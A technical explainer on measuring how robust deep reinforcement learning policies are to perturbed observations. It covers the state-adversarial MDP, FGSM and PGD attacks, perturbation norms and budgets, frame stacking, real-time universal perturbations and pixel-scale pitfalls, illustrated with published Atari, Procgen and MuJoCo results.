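# Measuring how robust a reinforcement learning policy is to perturbed observations

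## Policies, observations and perturbations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on what the program currently observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. It is well documented that a change to a neural network's input can completely change its output, even when the change is too small for a person to see. Because a policy acts many times in a row, one wrong output can also lead to a situation that the program would otherwise never have encountered.

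To test for this weakness, an experimenter slightly alters a trained policy's observations, keeps its weights fixed and records what changes. Such alterations need not come from an attacker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall.

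### The basic terms, in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and the policy controls one of them. The *state* is everything that determines how the game continues: the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's speed and direction, and the score. The *observation* is what the policy receives, here an image of the screen. A single image shows where the ball is but not its speed or direction, so policies are often given the last four screens at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses this approach, with each screen converted to greyscale, resized to 84 by 84 pixels and rescaled so that brightness runs from 0 to 1. Each observation is then a list of 28,224 numbers.

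An *action* is a joystick move (up, down or stay). The *reward* is +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the policy's own paddle misses, and 0 at every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the return lies between −21 and +21.

Training algorithms usually work with a discounted return, in which a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward according to how long it takes to arrive:

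$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t .$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won sixty steps from now counts for about 0.55 of a point won immediately. Huang and colleagues, however, reported test scores without discounting, and "return" with no qualifier means the undiscounted sum of rewards.

A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in state $s$; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return from following the policy from state $s$ onwards. The *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better or worse it is to take action $a$ first than to follow the policy from the start.

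Suppose the ball is about to pass just below the paddle. Moving down saves the point and has a Q-value of, say, 0.4, while moving up loses it and has a Q-value of −0.6. If the policy always moves down here, the value of the state is 0.4 and the advantage of moving up is −1. Half a second earlier, when the ball is still on its way to the opponent, there is time to correct almost any move, so all three actions have advantages close to zero and changing the action has little effect on the expected return.

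Two training algorithms appear throughout the robustness literature. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every available action, and its policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network that outputs action probabilities directly. It raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and limits how much each update changes the policy.

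Atari policies normally see grey images like those described above. Procgen policies see small colour images from a collection of games whose levels a program generates afresh, so that a policy can't memorise them. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the policy drives the joints of a simulated body and observes a vector. For the two-legged Walker2d, this vector has 17 entries, all positions and velocities of the body and its joints. For Humanoid it has 376, most of which describe other physical quantities, such as inertias and forces. The actions in these MuJoCo tasks are continuous quantities such as torques, so "a different action" has no obvious meaning without some measure of distance.

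### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard mathematical model of a game like Pong is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states, the actions, the reward function $R$, the discount factor and the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Zhang and colleagues add one ingredient to obtain the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, or SA-MDP: for every state $s$, a set $B(s)$ of states that an adversary may show the policy instead. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks a member of this set. One step then runs as follows:

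$$\nu(s) \in B(s), \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s)), \qquad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a).$$

The policy acts on the perturbed observation $\nu(s)$, but the environment uses the true state $s$ to determine the next state and reward. In Pong, the adversary might tint some pixels so that the network responds as if the ball were lower. The paddle then moves down even though the ball's actual position hasn't changed, and the game continues with the paddle in the wrong place.

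In most experiments $B(s)$ is a box around the true observation. Every number in the observation may move by at most $\epsilon$, the *perturbation budget*, whose meaning depends on the units of the observation:

$$B(s) = \{\hat s : \|\hat s - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The notation does not distinguish between state and observation. This is harmless if the reader remembers that on Atari the adversary edits an array of pixels, often producing an image that the game could never render.

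For a fixed policy the worst adversary has a clean description. Zhang and colleagues assume an adversary whose choice depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time, and they show that randomising would gain it nothing. The lowest value it can force satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\bigr],$$

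and applying the right-hand side over and over converges to the answer from any initial guess.

Zhang and colleagues give a toy problem with three states, two actions and an adversary that may display any state in place of any other. One policy takes the correct action everywhere and collects a reward of 1 per step, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a value of 100. The adversary can make it take the wrong action every time, which reduces its value to 0. A policy that picks either action with equal probability in every state has a value of 50, and the adversary can't lower it because the policy's actions don't depend on its observations. A policy that takes the same action everywhere has a value of 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third, again regardless of the adversary. Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every state. A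 ranking of policies tested under attack can therefore depend on where the episodes start.

Other robustness research perturbs other parts of the loop. In a robust MDP, the policy observes the true state, but the transition probabilities change. This setting suits questions about a heavier robot, a longer limb or, in Pong, a faster ball. An attack on the executed action corrupts the action after the policy chooses it and leaves the observation and the dynamics unchanged. In a two-player game, the opponent observes the true state and changes it through its own moves. A policy can do well in one of these settings and badly in another.

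Perturbing observations has a property that the other disturbances lack, and Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, state it plainly: an altered observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's decision at that step. All lost return therefore has to pass through changed actions. (This holds for a policy that acts on the current observation alone. A policy with memory can store a corrupted observation and go wrong several steps later.)

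### Random noise, FGSM and PGD

The equation for $\tilde V$ cannot be solved in practice when an observation has 28,224 entries, because nobody can search all of $B(s)$ at every state. Experimenters instead use attacks, which are procedures that look for one damaging member of $B(s)$.

Random noise is the crudest perturbation and has no objective. It shifts each entry of the observation by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. This is usually weak against a neural network, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why. In a model with output $w^\top x$ and $n$ weights of average size $m$, moving every entry by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. Random shifts mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size and each entry moves by $+\epsilon$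 or $-\epsilon$ at random, the typical change is only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For the Atari input, $\sqrt{n}$ is 168, so the aligned perturbation changes the output 168 times as much as a typical random one with the same $\epsilon$.

Real policies aren't linear, but Zhang and colleagues still found a large gap between the effects of random noise and attacks. Their ordinary PPO policy for the one-legged MuJoCo robot Hopper averaged a return of 3,168 on clean observations and 2,915 under random noise, which alone would suggest that it was fairly robust. The strongest of five attacks at the same budget reduced the average return to 734.

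The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, carries the linear argument over to networks. It takes a loss $J$ that grows as the network moves away from its original answer, computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, and shifts every entry by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr).$$

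Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the output that the attack is meant to change. For a policy, $y$ is the most probable action on the clean observation, and $J$ is the cross-entropy, which rises as the probability of that action falls. The computation takes one forward and one backward pass. It would be exact if the loss were linear in the input. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as designed for speed rather than for the best result.

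*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) pursues the same objective in several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. For a box this amounts to clipping each entry. In their DQN experiments Zhang and colleagues set the step size to $\epsilon/K$ for an attack of $K$ steps, so the steps together can just reach the edge of the box. With ten steps and a budget of 1/255, PGD took their ordinary DQN on Pong from a return of +21 to −21, from winning every point to losing every point.

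Neither attack is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that gradient-based attacks won't do much better than PGD, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Their experiments used image classifiers, not reinforcement learning policies.

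FGSM and PGD have a further limitation when applied to policies, because their loss does not account for reward. They push the policy away from its preferred action regardless of which action replaces it. In Pong, the replacement may be a small paddle movement that does no harm because the ball is far away. Stronger attacks target the return directly. The return under FGSM or PGD is therefore an upper estimate of the worst-case return, which may be much lower.

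### The first results on Atari

Huang and colleagues brought FGSM to reinforcement learning, testing it on policies trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C to play four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). For each combination of algorithm and game, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept up to three of the best and averaged the return over ten episodes. TRPO and A3C train networks that output action probabilities, but a DQN policy always takes the top action, so the gradient of its output is zero almost everywhere and FGSM can't use it to choose a perturbation. They therefore converted DQN's Q-values into probabilities to compute the attack, and left the policy itself deterministic.

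In many cases a budget of 0.001, less than one grey level of an 8-bit image, cut the return by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's tended to be the most vulnerable. When Huang and colleagues limited the total change to the image instead of the change per pixel, the attack on one Pong frame added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy then missed the ball. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy for the same game also lowered the return, though by less, so the attacker didn't need the target policy's weights.

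Huang and colleagues described their study as the first to attack a reinforcement learning policy at test time. Schott and colleagues instead credit Behzadan and Munir, who showed in the same year that DQNs were susceptible to perturbed observations, and treat the study by Huang and colleagues as support for that finding.

### What one test can measure

A test of this kind can distinguish the size of the disturbance, the change in the policy's actions, and the loss of return. The budget, together with its norm and units, sets the size of the disturbance before the episode begins. To measure the change in actions, the experimenter gives the policy both the clean and the perturbed observation at each step and compares the two resulting actions. Measuring the loss of return requires running whole episodes with and without the attack. The *return loss* is the clean return minus the return under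 attack.

The size of a perturbation, how often it changes the policy's actions, and how much it lowers the return are separate quantities, and none of them determines the others. A Pong policy whose paddle jitters whenever the ball is far away may change its action at most steps and still win 21 to 0, while another may change its action only just before contact and lose every point. The result that made the subject known, a return cut in half at a perturbation budget of 0.001, covers the size of the perturbation and the loss of return, but not whether the policies' actions changed at half of all steps or at only a handful.

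## The perturbation budget: what it limits

A full statement of a perturbation budget gives the norm that measures the perturbation, the radius $\epsilon$, the point between sensor and network where the perturbation enters, the time steps at which the attacker may act, and what the attacker knows about the policy. The norm and the radius fix the set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show, and the other terms determine which of those observations the attacker can find and deliver. For example, when Huang and colleagues halved Atari returns with a budget of 0.001, each of the 28,224 numbers in the network's input could change by up to 0.001 at every step, and the attacker computed the changes from the network's own weights. Changing any of these conditions makes it a different test, even if $\epsilon$ is still 0.001.

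### Four ways to measure size

Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to the $d$ entries of an observation. Four measures of its size are in use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0 .$$

(The last isn't strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 size unchanged, but the literature calls it one.)

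In an image, an L-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel, so the attacker can alter every pixel slightly but none strongly. An L2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes, which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in one patch. An L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes in brightness, so the attacker can turn a few pixels fully black or white and leave the rest alone. Huang and colleagues' attack drew a fake ball in Pong under an L1 limit. An L0 limit caps the number of altered entries but not how much each one changes.

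The measures disagree about which of two perturbations is larger. Here are three changes to a stack of four Atari frames, with brightness running from 0 to 1:

| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28,224 entries move by 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.168 | 28.2 | 28,224 |
| 28 entries go from black to white | 1 | 5.3 | 28 | 28 |
| One entry goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

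A simple inequality connects the columns. If no entry moves by more than $\epsilon$, each squared change is at most $\epsilon^2$, and there are $d$ of them, so

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d\,\epsilon^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{d},$$

with equality when every entry moves by exactly $\epsilon$. The same reasoning gives $\|\delta\|_1 \le \epsilon d$. For the Atari stack $\sqrt{d}$ is 168, which is where the 0.168 in the table comes from.

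An L2 budget of 0.168 lets the attacker put the whole change into a single entry, moving it by 0.168, or about 43 of 255 grey levels. A policy that withstands every L2 perturbation up to size 1 is guaranteed to withstand L-infinity perturbations only up to 1/168, or about one and a half grey levels.

Huang and colleagues used this conversion to match their attackers' budgets. For a given $\epsilon$, the L2 attacker received a budget of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ and the L1 attacker a budget of $\epsilon d$. They found that the L1 attacker lowered returns the most at the same $\epsilon$. Some of that advantage comes from the matching, because the L1 budget allows every perturbation that the L2 budget allows, and the L2 budget allows every perturbation that the L-infinity budget allows.

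A linear model shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose that only 100 of the 28,224 entries affect the output, each with a weight of size $m$. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the L-infinity attacker can change the output by $0.1m$, the L2 attacker by about $1.7m$ and the L1 attacker by about $28m$. If all the weights had the same size, the three attackers could change the output by the same amount. Pong is presumably closer to the first case, because the ball and paddles cover a small part of the screen. If Huang and colleagues had instead given all three attackers a radius of 0.001 in their own norm, the L-infinity attacker would have had the most freedom and the L1 attacker the least. The L1 attacker could only have moved one entry by 0.001 or divided that amount among several.

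Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, limited the number of pixels instead. Their attacker could change between one and ten pixels of a selected frame, each to any grey value. They tested policies trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR on six Atari games. In Breakout, where the policy moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, changing one pixel out of 7,056 cut the return by more than half for all four algorithms. In Qbert, changing two pixels cut the DQN policy's return from 10,000 to 0. A one-pixel attack has the smallest possible L0 size, but its L-infinity size can be 1, the largest possible.

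An L0 budget can apply to actions instead of pixels. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) uses one to limit how many actions an attacker may replace during an episode. The attack does not change the observations.

### Where the perturbation enters

*The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) lists the parts of a reinforcement learning system that an attacker could reach: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the stored experience and the actuators. Rearranging obstacles on a road changes the true state, while blinding a car's camera with a laser changes only the observation.

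There are further stages between the camera and the network. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) starts with a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels, then converts it to greyscale, shrinks it and rescales it as Huang and colleagues did. This reduces the frame from 100,800 numbers to 7,056. Shrinking can blend neighbouring pixels and so cancel a perturbation of the colour frame that alternates between them, but it does not affect a perturbation added to the final array.

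Rounding can matter even more. Huang and colleagues note that their perturbed frames at $\epsilon = 0.001$ become identical to the clean ones when rounded to ordinary 8-bit images. Such a perturbation may halve the return if the attacker can write decimal fractions directly into the network's input, but it has no effect if the attacker has to supply an 8-bit image. Qu and colleagues avoided the problem by changing pixels in whole grey levels.

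### Limits over time

Most tests renew the budget at every step. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), for example, confines each perturbed observation to a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the true state at that step. The attacker can't save unused budget for later. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set a single limit $B$ for the whole episode:

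$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \;\le\; B .$$

Here the attacker may spend everything on one frame or spread it over $T$ frames, in which case each gets $B/\sqrt{T}$.

Kumar and colleagues used a version of Pong that ends after one point, typically after about 100 steps. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel of every new frame by one grey level, 1/255. The L2 perturbation is then 84/255, or 0.33, for each frame of 7,056 pixels, and 3.3 for the whole episode. An attacker with an episode budget of 3.3 could do this, or could instead leave 99 frames unchanged and turn ten pixels of the remaining frame from black to white. A per-step limit of one grey level would rule out the second attack.

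For the L-infinity norm, a per-step budget and an episode budget are the same, because the largest change in an episode is the largest change at any step. For other norms, the gap between them widens as episodes get longer. A per-step radius of $\epsilon$ adds up to $\sqrt{T}\,\epsilon$ over an episode in L2 and to $T\epsilon$ in L1, so a fixed episode budget becomes stricter per step as the episode lengthens. Kumar and colleagues report that their guarantees do not scale with the length of the game, which is a reason not to extend their one-point results to longer games.

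Guarantees for per-step and episode-wide budgets are also hard to compare. Mu and colleagues use episode-wide L1 and L2 budgets. They found that an earlier method gave much weaker guarantees than theirs, and suggest this may be because it focuses on per-step perturbations.

A budget can also cap how many steps the attacker perturbs. Behzadan and Munir describe limiting both the number of pixels altered per step and the frequency of attacks, to at most one frame in every N. They report that Lin and colleagues, attacking DQN and A3C policies on Atari, did as much damage by perturbing 25% of observations as by perturbing all of them. Qu and colleagues altered one pixel in an average of six frames per episode, about 1% of the average episode's 535 frames, and the return of their DQN policy for Breakout fell from 224 to 13.7. For the PPO policy, altering 27 frames was enough to cause a large drop.

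The share of attacked steps is easy to misreport because attacks change how long an episode lasts. Qu and colleagues found that episodes became shorter as the attacker altered more frames, since a policy that misses the ball loses lives. Six altered frames are about 1% of a 535-frame game but 6% of one that ends after 100 frames. Reporting both the number of altered frames and the episode length avoids this ambiguity.

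The rule for selecting frames is not a budget either. Qu and colleagues attacked only frames where the policy seemed confident, and they varied the confidence threshold. At a given threshold, they attacked far fewer frames for the DQN policies than for the others, because converting Q-values into probabilities made the DQN policies look less confident. DQN's apparent stability on Pong and Seaquest as the threshold rose may therefore reflect a lighter attack.

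The number of perturbations an attacker computes can be smaller than the number of frames it attacks. Behzadan and Munir summarise experiments by Kos and Song on A3C policies still in training on Pong. Perturbing frames only at intervals did little damage. When the attacker altered every frame, computing a new perturbation at every tenth frame and reusing it in between did almost as much damage as computing a new one every time.

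### Frame stacking

An Atari policy usually receives the last four frames as input. At step $t$ its input is $(o_{t-3}, o_{t-2}, o_{t-1}, o_t)$, and at the next step it is $(o_{t-2}, o_{t-1}, o_t, o_{t+1})$. Each frame appears in four successive inputs, so an attacker who perturbs every input separately can show the policy four different versions of it. In Pong, this attacker can change the ball's apparent motion by moving the ball in a frame that the policy has already received.

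Kumar and colleagues let the attacker perturb each frame only once, when it first arrives, and the altered frame then stays the same in later stacks. They argue that an attacker may plausibly control what a policy observes without controlling its memory of past observations. Mu and colleagues adopt the same rule, and *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) likewise forbids changes to frames that the target has already stacked. Under this rule, the attacker chooses 7,056 numbers per step instead of 28,224, and they remain in the next three inputs even if a different perturbation would then work better.

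Stacking also affects how attacks are measured. If an experimenter sums squared changes over inputs instead of frames, each altered frame counts four times and the L2 size of the same attack doubles. The phrase "1% of steps attacked" is also ambiguous, because one altered frame can affect four decisions. If it means the attacker edited 1% of the frames, up to 4% of the policy's decisions used an altered input.

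### What an attacker could do in real time

Tekgul and Marchal asked which attacks would work in a game that doesn't pause for the attacker. Their attacker knows the policy's weights and can read its memory, but can't write to that memory or return the game to an earlier state. They argue that an attacker with write access wouldn't need subtle perturbations. Atari frames arrive 60 times a second. After subtracting the time their DQN policy for Pong takes to respond, they calculated that the attacker has 0.0163 seconds to alter a frame.

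FGSM is quick enough, but it computes its perturbation from the complete stack, so it has to change frames already in memory. A second attack, OSFW, averages gradients over the first states of an episode and adds the resulting pattern to all later states. This calculation takes several seconds, during which the game would have to stop.

Tekgul and Marchal's alternative is a *universal perturbation*, a pattern that the attacker prepares in advance and adds to whatever the policy observes. OSFW(U) computes the OSFW pattern from an episode recorded beforehand. UAP-S uses recorded states to find a pattern that changes the action in as many of them as possible. Its pattern has a separate part for each of the four frames, while UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. Preparing the two UAP attacks for the DQN policy took 36 and 138 seconds, but adding them during play took almost no time.

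Their Pong results all use the L-infinity norm with radius $\epsilon = 0.01$. The last column adds a defence called Visual Foresight, which predicts each frame from earlier frames and actions and uses the prediction when the actual input looks altered.

| Attack | Time during play (seconds) | Obstacle in real time | Return, ordinary DQN | Return with Visual Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.0 | 21.0 |
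| FGSM | 0.0013 | Has to rewrite stored frames | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| OSFW | 5.3 | Has to stop the game | −20.0 | −19.7 |
| UAP-S | 0.000027 | None | −21.0 | 0.7 |
| UAP-O | 0.000027 | None | −19.8 | 0.4 |
| OSFW(U) | 0.000027 | None | −21.0 | −21.0 |

In an evaluation with FGSM alone, the defended policy would have appeared perfectly robust at a budget of 0.01. The same policy lost every point under OSFW(U), which doesn't need write access to memory. FGSM gives the attacker more freedom but did less damage here, because extra freedom helps only if the attack uses it well.

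The claim that UAP-S needs no rewriting holds only if successive stacks share no frames. Tekgul and Marchal describe a policy that builds a new stack at every fourth frame, so its stacks need not overlap. If they did, a frame would need a different part of the UAP-S pattern each time it moved to a new position in the stack. UAP-O would still work, since its pattern is the same in every position.

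They also found that, at the same $\epsilon$, the UAP patterns were smaller than the perturbations from the other attacks, because the method searches for the smallest change that alters the action. FGSM generally changes every entry by the full amount allowed. The budget sets only the maximum size, so two attacks with the same budget may produce perturbations of very different sizes.

In their comparison of defences, differences in return also can't be attributed to training alone. The robustly trained policies they tested, from Zhang and colleagues, take one frame as input, while the ordinary policies take four. With one frame, the attacker has no earlier frames to alter, and the same L-infinity radius permits only half the maximum L2 change to the input.

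### What the attacker knows

An attacker with the policy's weights (a *white-box* attacker) can compute gradients directly. The term *black-box* covers several weaker positions. Huang and colleagues covered two of them by training some substitute policies with the target's algorithm and others with a different one. Using a different algorithm generally weakened the attack at equal $\epsilon$, although in most cases L1 perturbations transferred between algorithms with almost no loss of effect. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an attacker who records the target's observations and Q-values and trains a substitute to imitate them. The attacker in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* works from recorded episodes, without access even to the training environment.

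The attacker in Qu and colleagues can query the policy and see its action probabilities, but not its weights. A genetic algorithm proposes altered pixels and keeps the best candidates, using up to 400 queries per frame. Tekgul and Marchal's figures imply that a DQN responds in roughly 0.0004 seconds on their hardware, so 400 queries in sequence would take about 0.15 seconds, or nine frames of play. Qu and colleagues found that starting the search from the previous frame's perturbation often sped it up greatly, and in some cases that perturbation worked again without any search.

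### The smallest budget that causes a failure

Instead of fixing $\epsilon$ and recording the return, an experimenter can fix a failure and look for the smallest $\epsilon$ that produces it:

$$\epsilon^*_c = \min\{\epsilon : \text{return under attack at budget } \epsilon \text{ is at most } c\}.$$

Behzadan and Munir describe the smallest $\epsilon$ at which an attack succeeds as a common measure of robustness, although they consider the metrics in this literature generally ad hoc.

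This inverse measure is more informative when returns at a fixed budget are at their minimum or maximum. In Tekgul and Marchal's FGSM results on Pong, for example, the ordinary policy averaged −20.5 at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and the robustly trained one −21.0, so a test at that budget alone would show no benefit from robust training. At 0.01, however, the ordinary policy lost every point and the robust one won every point. At 0.02 the robust policy averaged −14.6. If failure means a negative return, the ordinary policy fails at or below 0.01 and the robust one between 0.01 and 0.02.

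When the size of the disturbance is known, as with a sensor of specified accuracy, the return loss at that size directly measures the practical effect. The inverse measure, $\epsilon^*$, is also awkward when performance declines gradually, because it depends on the chosen failure threshold. In Freeway, where the policy guides a chicken across a road, the robust policy scored 30.0 on clean observations, 29.8 under FGSM at 0.02 and 21.1 at 0.05. A failure threshold of 25 puts $\epsilon^*$ between 0.02 and 0.05, but with a threshold of 15 the policy never fails in the tested range.

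A measured $\epsilon^*$ is also only an upper estimate of the true one, since a stronger attack might succeed with a smaller budget. A given attack doesn't always do more damage with a larger budget. Against the Pong policy with Visual Foresight, UAP-S left a return of 0.7 at a budget of 0.01, 9.4 at 0.02 and 7.6 at 0.05. The worst-case return can't rise with the budget, because an attacker with a budget of 0.02 can use the perturbation that worked at 0.01. An experimenter who saw a good return at one large budget and concluded that all smaller budgets were safe would be wrong here. Testing a range of budgets, and reusing the most damaging perturbation from smaller budgets at larger ones, avoids this error.

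The same inversion works for the other limits. Qu and colleagues' results can be read as a search for the fewest pixels or the fewest frames that make a policy fail. In each case the evaluator has to specify what counts as failure, because the smallest perturbation that changes one action in one state may be far smaller than the smallest one that loses the game.

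## Comparing budgets across environments with different pixel scales

An L-infinity budget limits how much each number in an observation may change, but how large a disturbance this allows depends on the number's units. Pixels run from 0 to 255 in some programs and from 0 to 1 in others, and a walking robot observes angles and velocities instead of pixels. Two experiments that both report $\epsilon = 0.05$ can therefore test very different disturbances.

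### One grey level on four scales

An 8-bit image stores each pixel as a whole number of grey levels from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 gives a scale from 0 to 1, on which one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Many image networks then subtract a mean $\mu$ and divide by a standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean cancels out of the difference between the perturbed and the clean pixel, so only the division changes the size of a perturbation $\delta$:

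$$\frac{(x+\delta)-\mu}{\sigma} - \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}.$$

A common $\sigma$ for the red channel is 0.229, which comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With this value, one grey level becomes 0.017. The table gives the size of one grey level on four scales and the change that a budget of 0.01 allows on each.

| Pixel scale | One grey level | Change allowed by $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
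|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 0.01 grey levels |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 2.55 grey levels |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 1.3 grey levels |
| 0 to 1, then divided by 0.229 | 0.017 | 0.6 grey levels |

If a paper doesn't state its pixel scale, a reader can get the budget wrong by a factor of 255. For example, if the paper reports $\epsilon = 1$ for pixels from 0 to 255, the attacker can change each pixel by one grey level. A reader who applies the same number to pixels from 0 to 1 lets the attacker replace the whole image. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Many programs keep frames on the 0-to-255 scale and divide by 255 inside the network. An experimenter who attacks those frames with a budget of 1/255 allows a change of only 1/255 of a grey level, so the policy looks robust because the attack changed almost nothing.

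*AVL-JEPA*, a recent robotics preprint by Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), contains this ambiguity. They test controllers that plan by using a learned model to predict the results of possible actions. They add random noise to the controllers' images and give its standard deviation as a plain number, up to 0.10. According to their appendix, they add the noise on the 0-to-255 scale. Read literally, 0.10 is then a tenth of a grey level, and only about one pixel value in 1.7 million would change after rounding to whole levels. Yet this noise cut the baseline controller's success rate from 96.0% to 15.3% on PushT, a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block to a target position. Random noise of a tenth of a grey level is very unlikely to cause that drop, so 0.10 presumably means a tenth of the full range, or 25.5 grey levels, but readers have to infer this from the results.

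### Rounding and clipping

If a clean pixel is a whole number of grey levels, rounding removes any change smaller than half a level, or 0.00196 on the 0-to-1 scale. Huang and colleagues halved many Atari returns with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a level. Those perturbations did harm only because the network received unrounded values.

The effect of a small perturbation also depends on when the program rounds pixel values. Shrinking a frame by averaging neighbouring pixels produces fractions, such as a brightness of 100.4. If the program rounds this to 100 before the attack, then adding a quarter of a level and rounding again gives 100, which removes the perturbation. If the program rounds only after the attack, the perturbed value of 100.65 becomes 101, while the clean value would have become 100. When the fractions are evenly spread, about a quarter of the pixels change by a full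 level, roughly four times the stated budget, and the rest don't change, so the L2 size of the perturbation doubles.

Rounding can push a perturbation over its budget even when the clean pixels are whole numbers. A change of 0.6 grey levels rounds to 1, which exceeds a limit of 0.6. For images that must stay 8-bit, it is simplest to state the budget in whole grey levels. A budget of 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale is 1.275 levels, so it allows a change of at most one level per pixel.

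Clipping restricts perturbed pixels to the valid range. A black pixel can't get darker, so the attacker loses every downward change to a black background. If half the intended changes on a black screen are downward, clipping removes them and reduces the perturbation's L2 size by a factor of about 1.4. Games with large black areas therefore give the attacker less freedom than games with mid-grey backgrounds. This difference doesn't arise without clipping, but the network then receives pixels darker than black, which no screen could show.

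### How many numbers the attacker can change

Even with identical units and rounding, an attacker can make a larger total change to a larger observation. If each of $d$ numbers may move by 1/255, the largest possible L2 size of the change is $\sqrt{d}/255$ and the largest L1 size is $d/255$. With the same L1 size, the attacker could instead move $d/255$ numbers from 0 to 1.

| Observation | Numbers | Largest L2 size | Largest L1 size |
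|---|---|---|---|
| One 84 × 84 grey frame | 7,056 | 0.33 | 28 |
| Four 84 × 84 grey frames | 28,224 | 0.66 | 111 |
| One 64 × 64 colour frame, as in Procgen | 12,288 | 0.43 | 48 |
| One 210 × 160 colour frame, as Atari produces | 100,800 | 1.25 | 395 |

At the same $\epsilon$, an attacker can make a perturbation about 1.5 times as large in L2 norm against a four-frame Atari policy as against a Procgen policy. Raising the Procgen budget to 1.5/255 would make the L2 sizes about equal, but each Procgen pixel could then change by more than each Atari pixel, so the budgets cannot match on both measures.

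*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same symbol $\epsilon$ for Atari, Procgen and MuJoCo. It reports that its robustly trained Procgen policies still collect high rewards under PGD at $\epsilon = 5/255$, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to five levels. For a MuJoCo joint angle divided by its standard deviation, the same $\epsilon$ (0.0196 as a decimal) would allow a shift of about 2% of that deviation. Robustness at 5/255 is therefore a meaningful result for Procgen, but it can't be used to predict how the same training method would do on a robot.

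### What the pixels show

Pixel count alone is a poor guide to difficulty because difficulty also depends on what the pixels show. If an object's brightness differs from its background's by $c$, an attacker can hide the object whenever $c \le 2\epsilon$ by brightening the darker of the two and darkening the other, each by up to $\epsilon$. A budget of 1/255 can hide objects within two grey levels of their background, and 5/255 can hide objects within ten.

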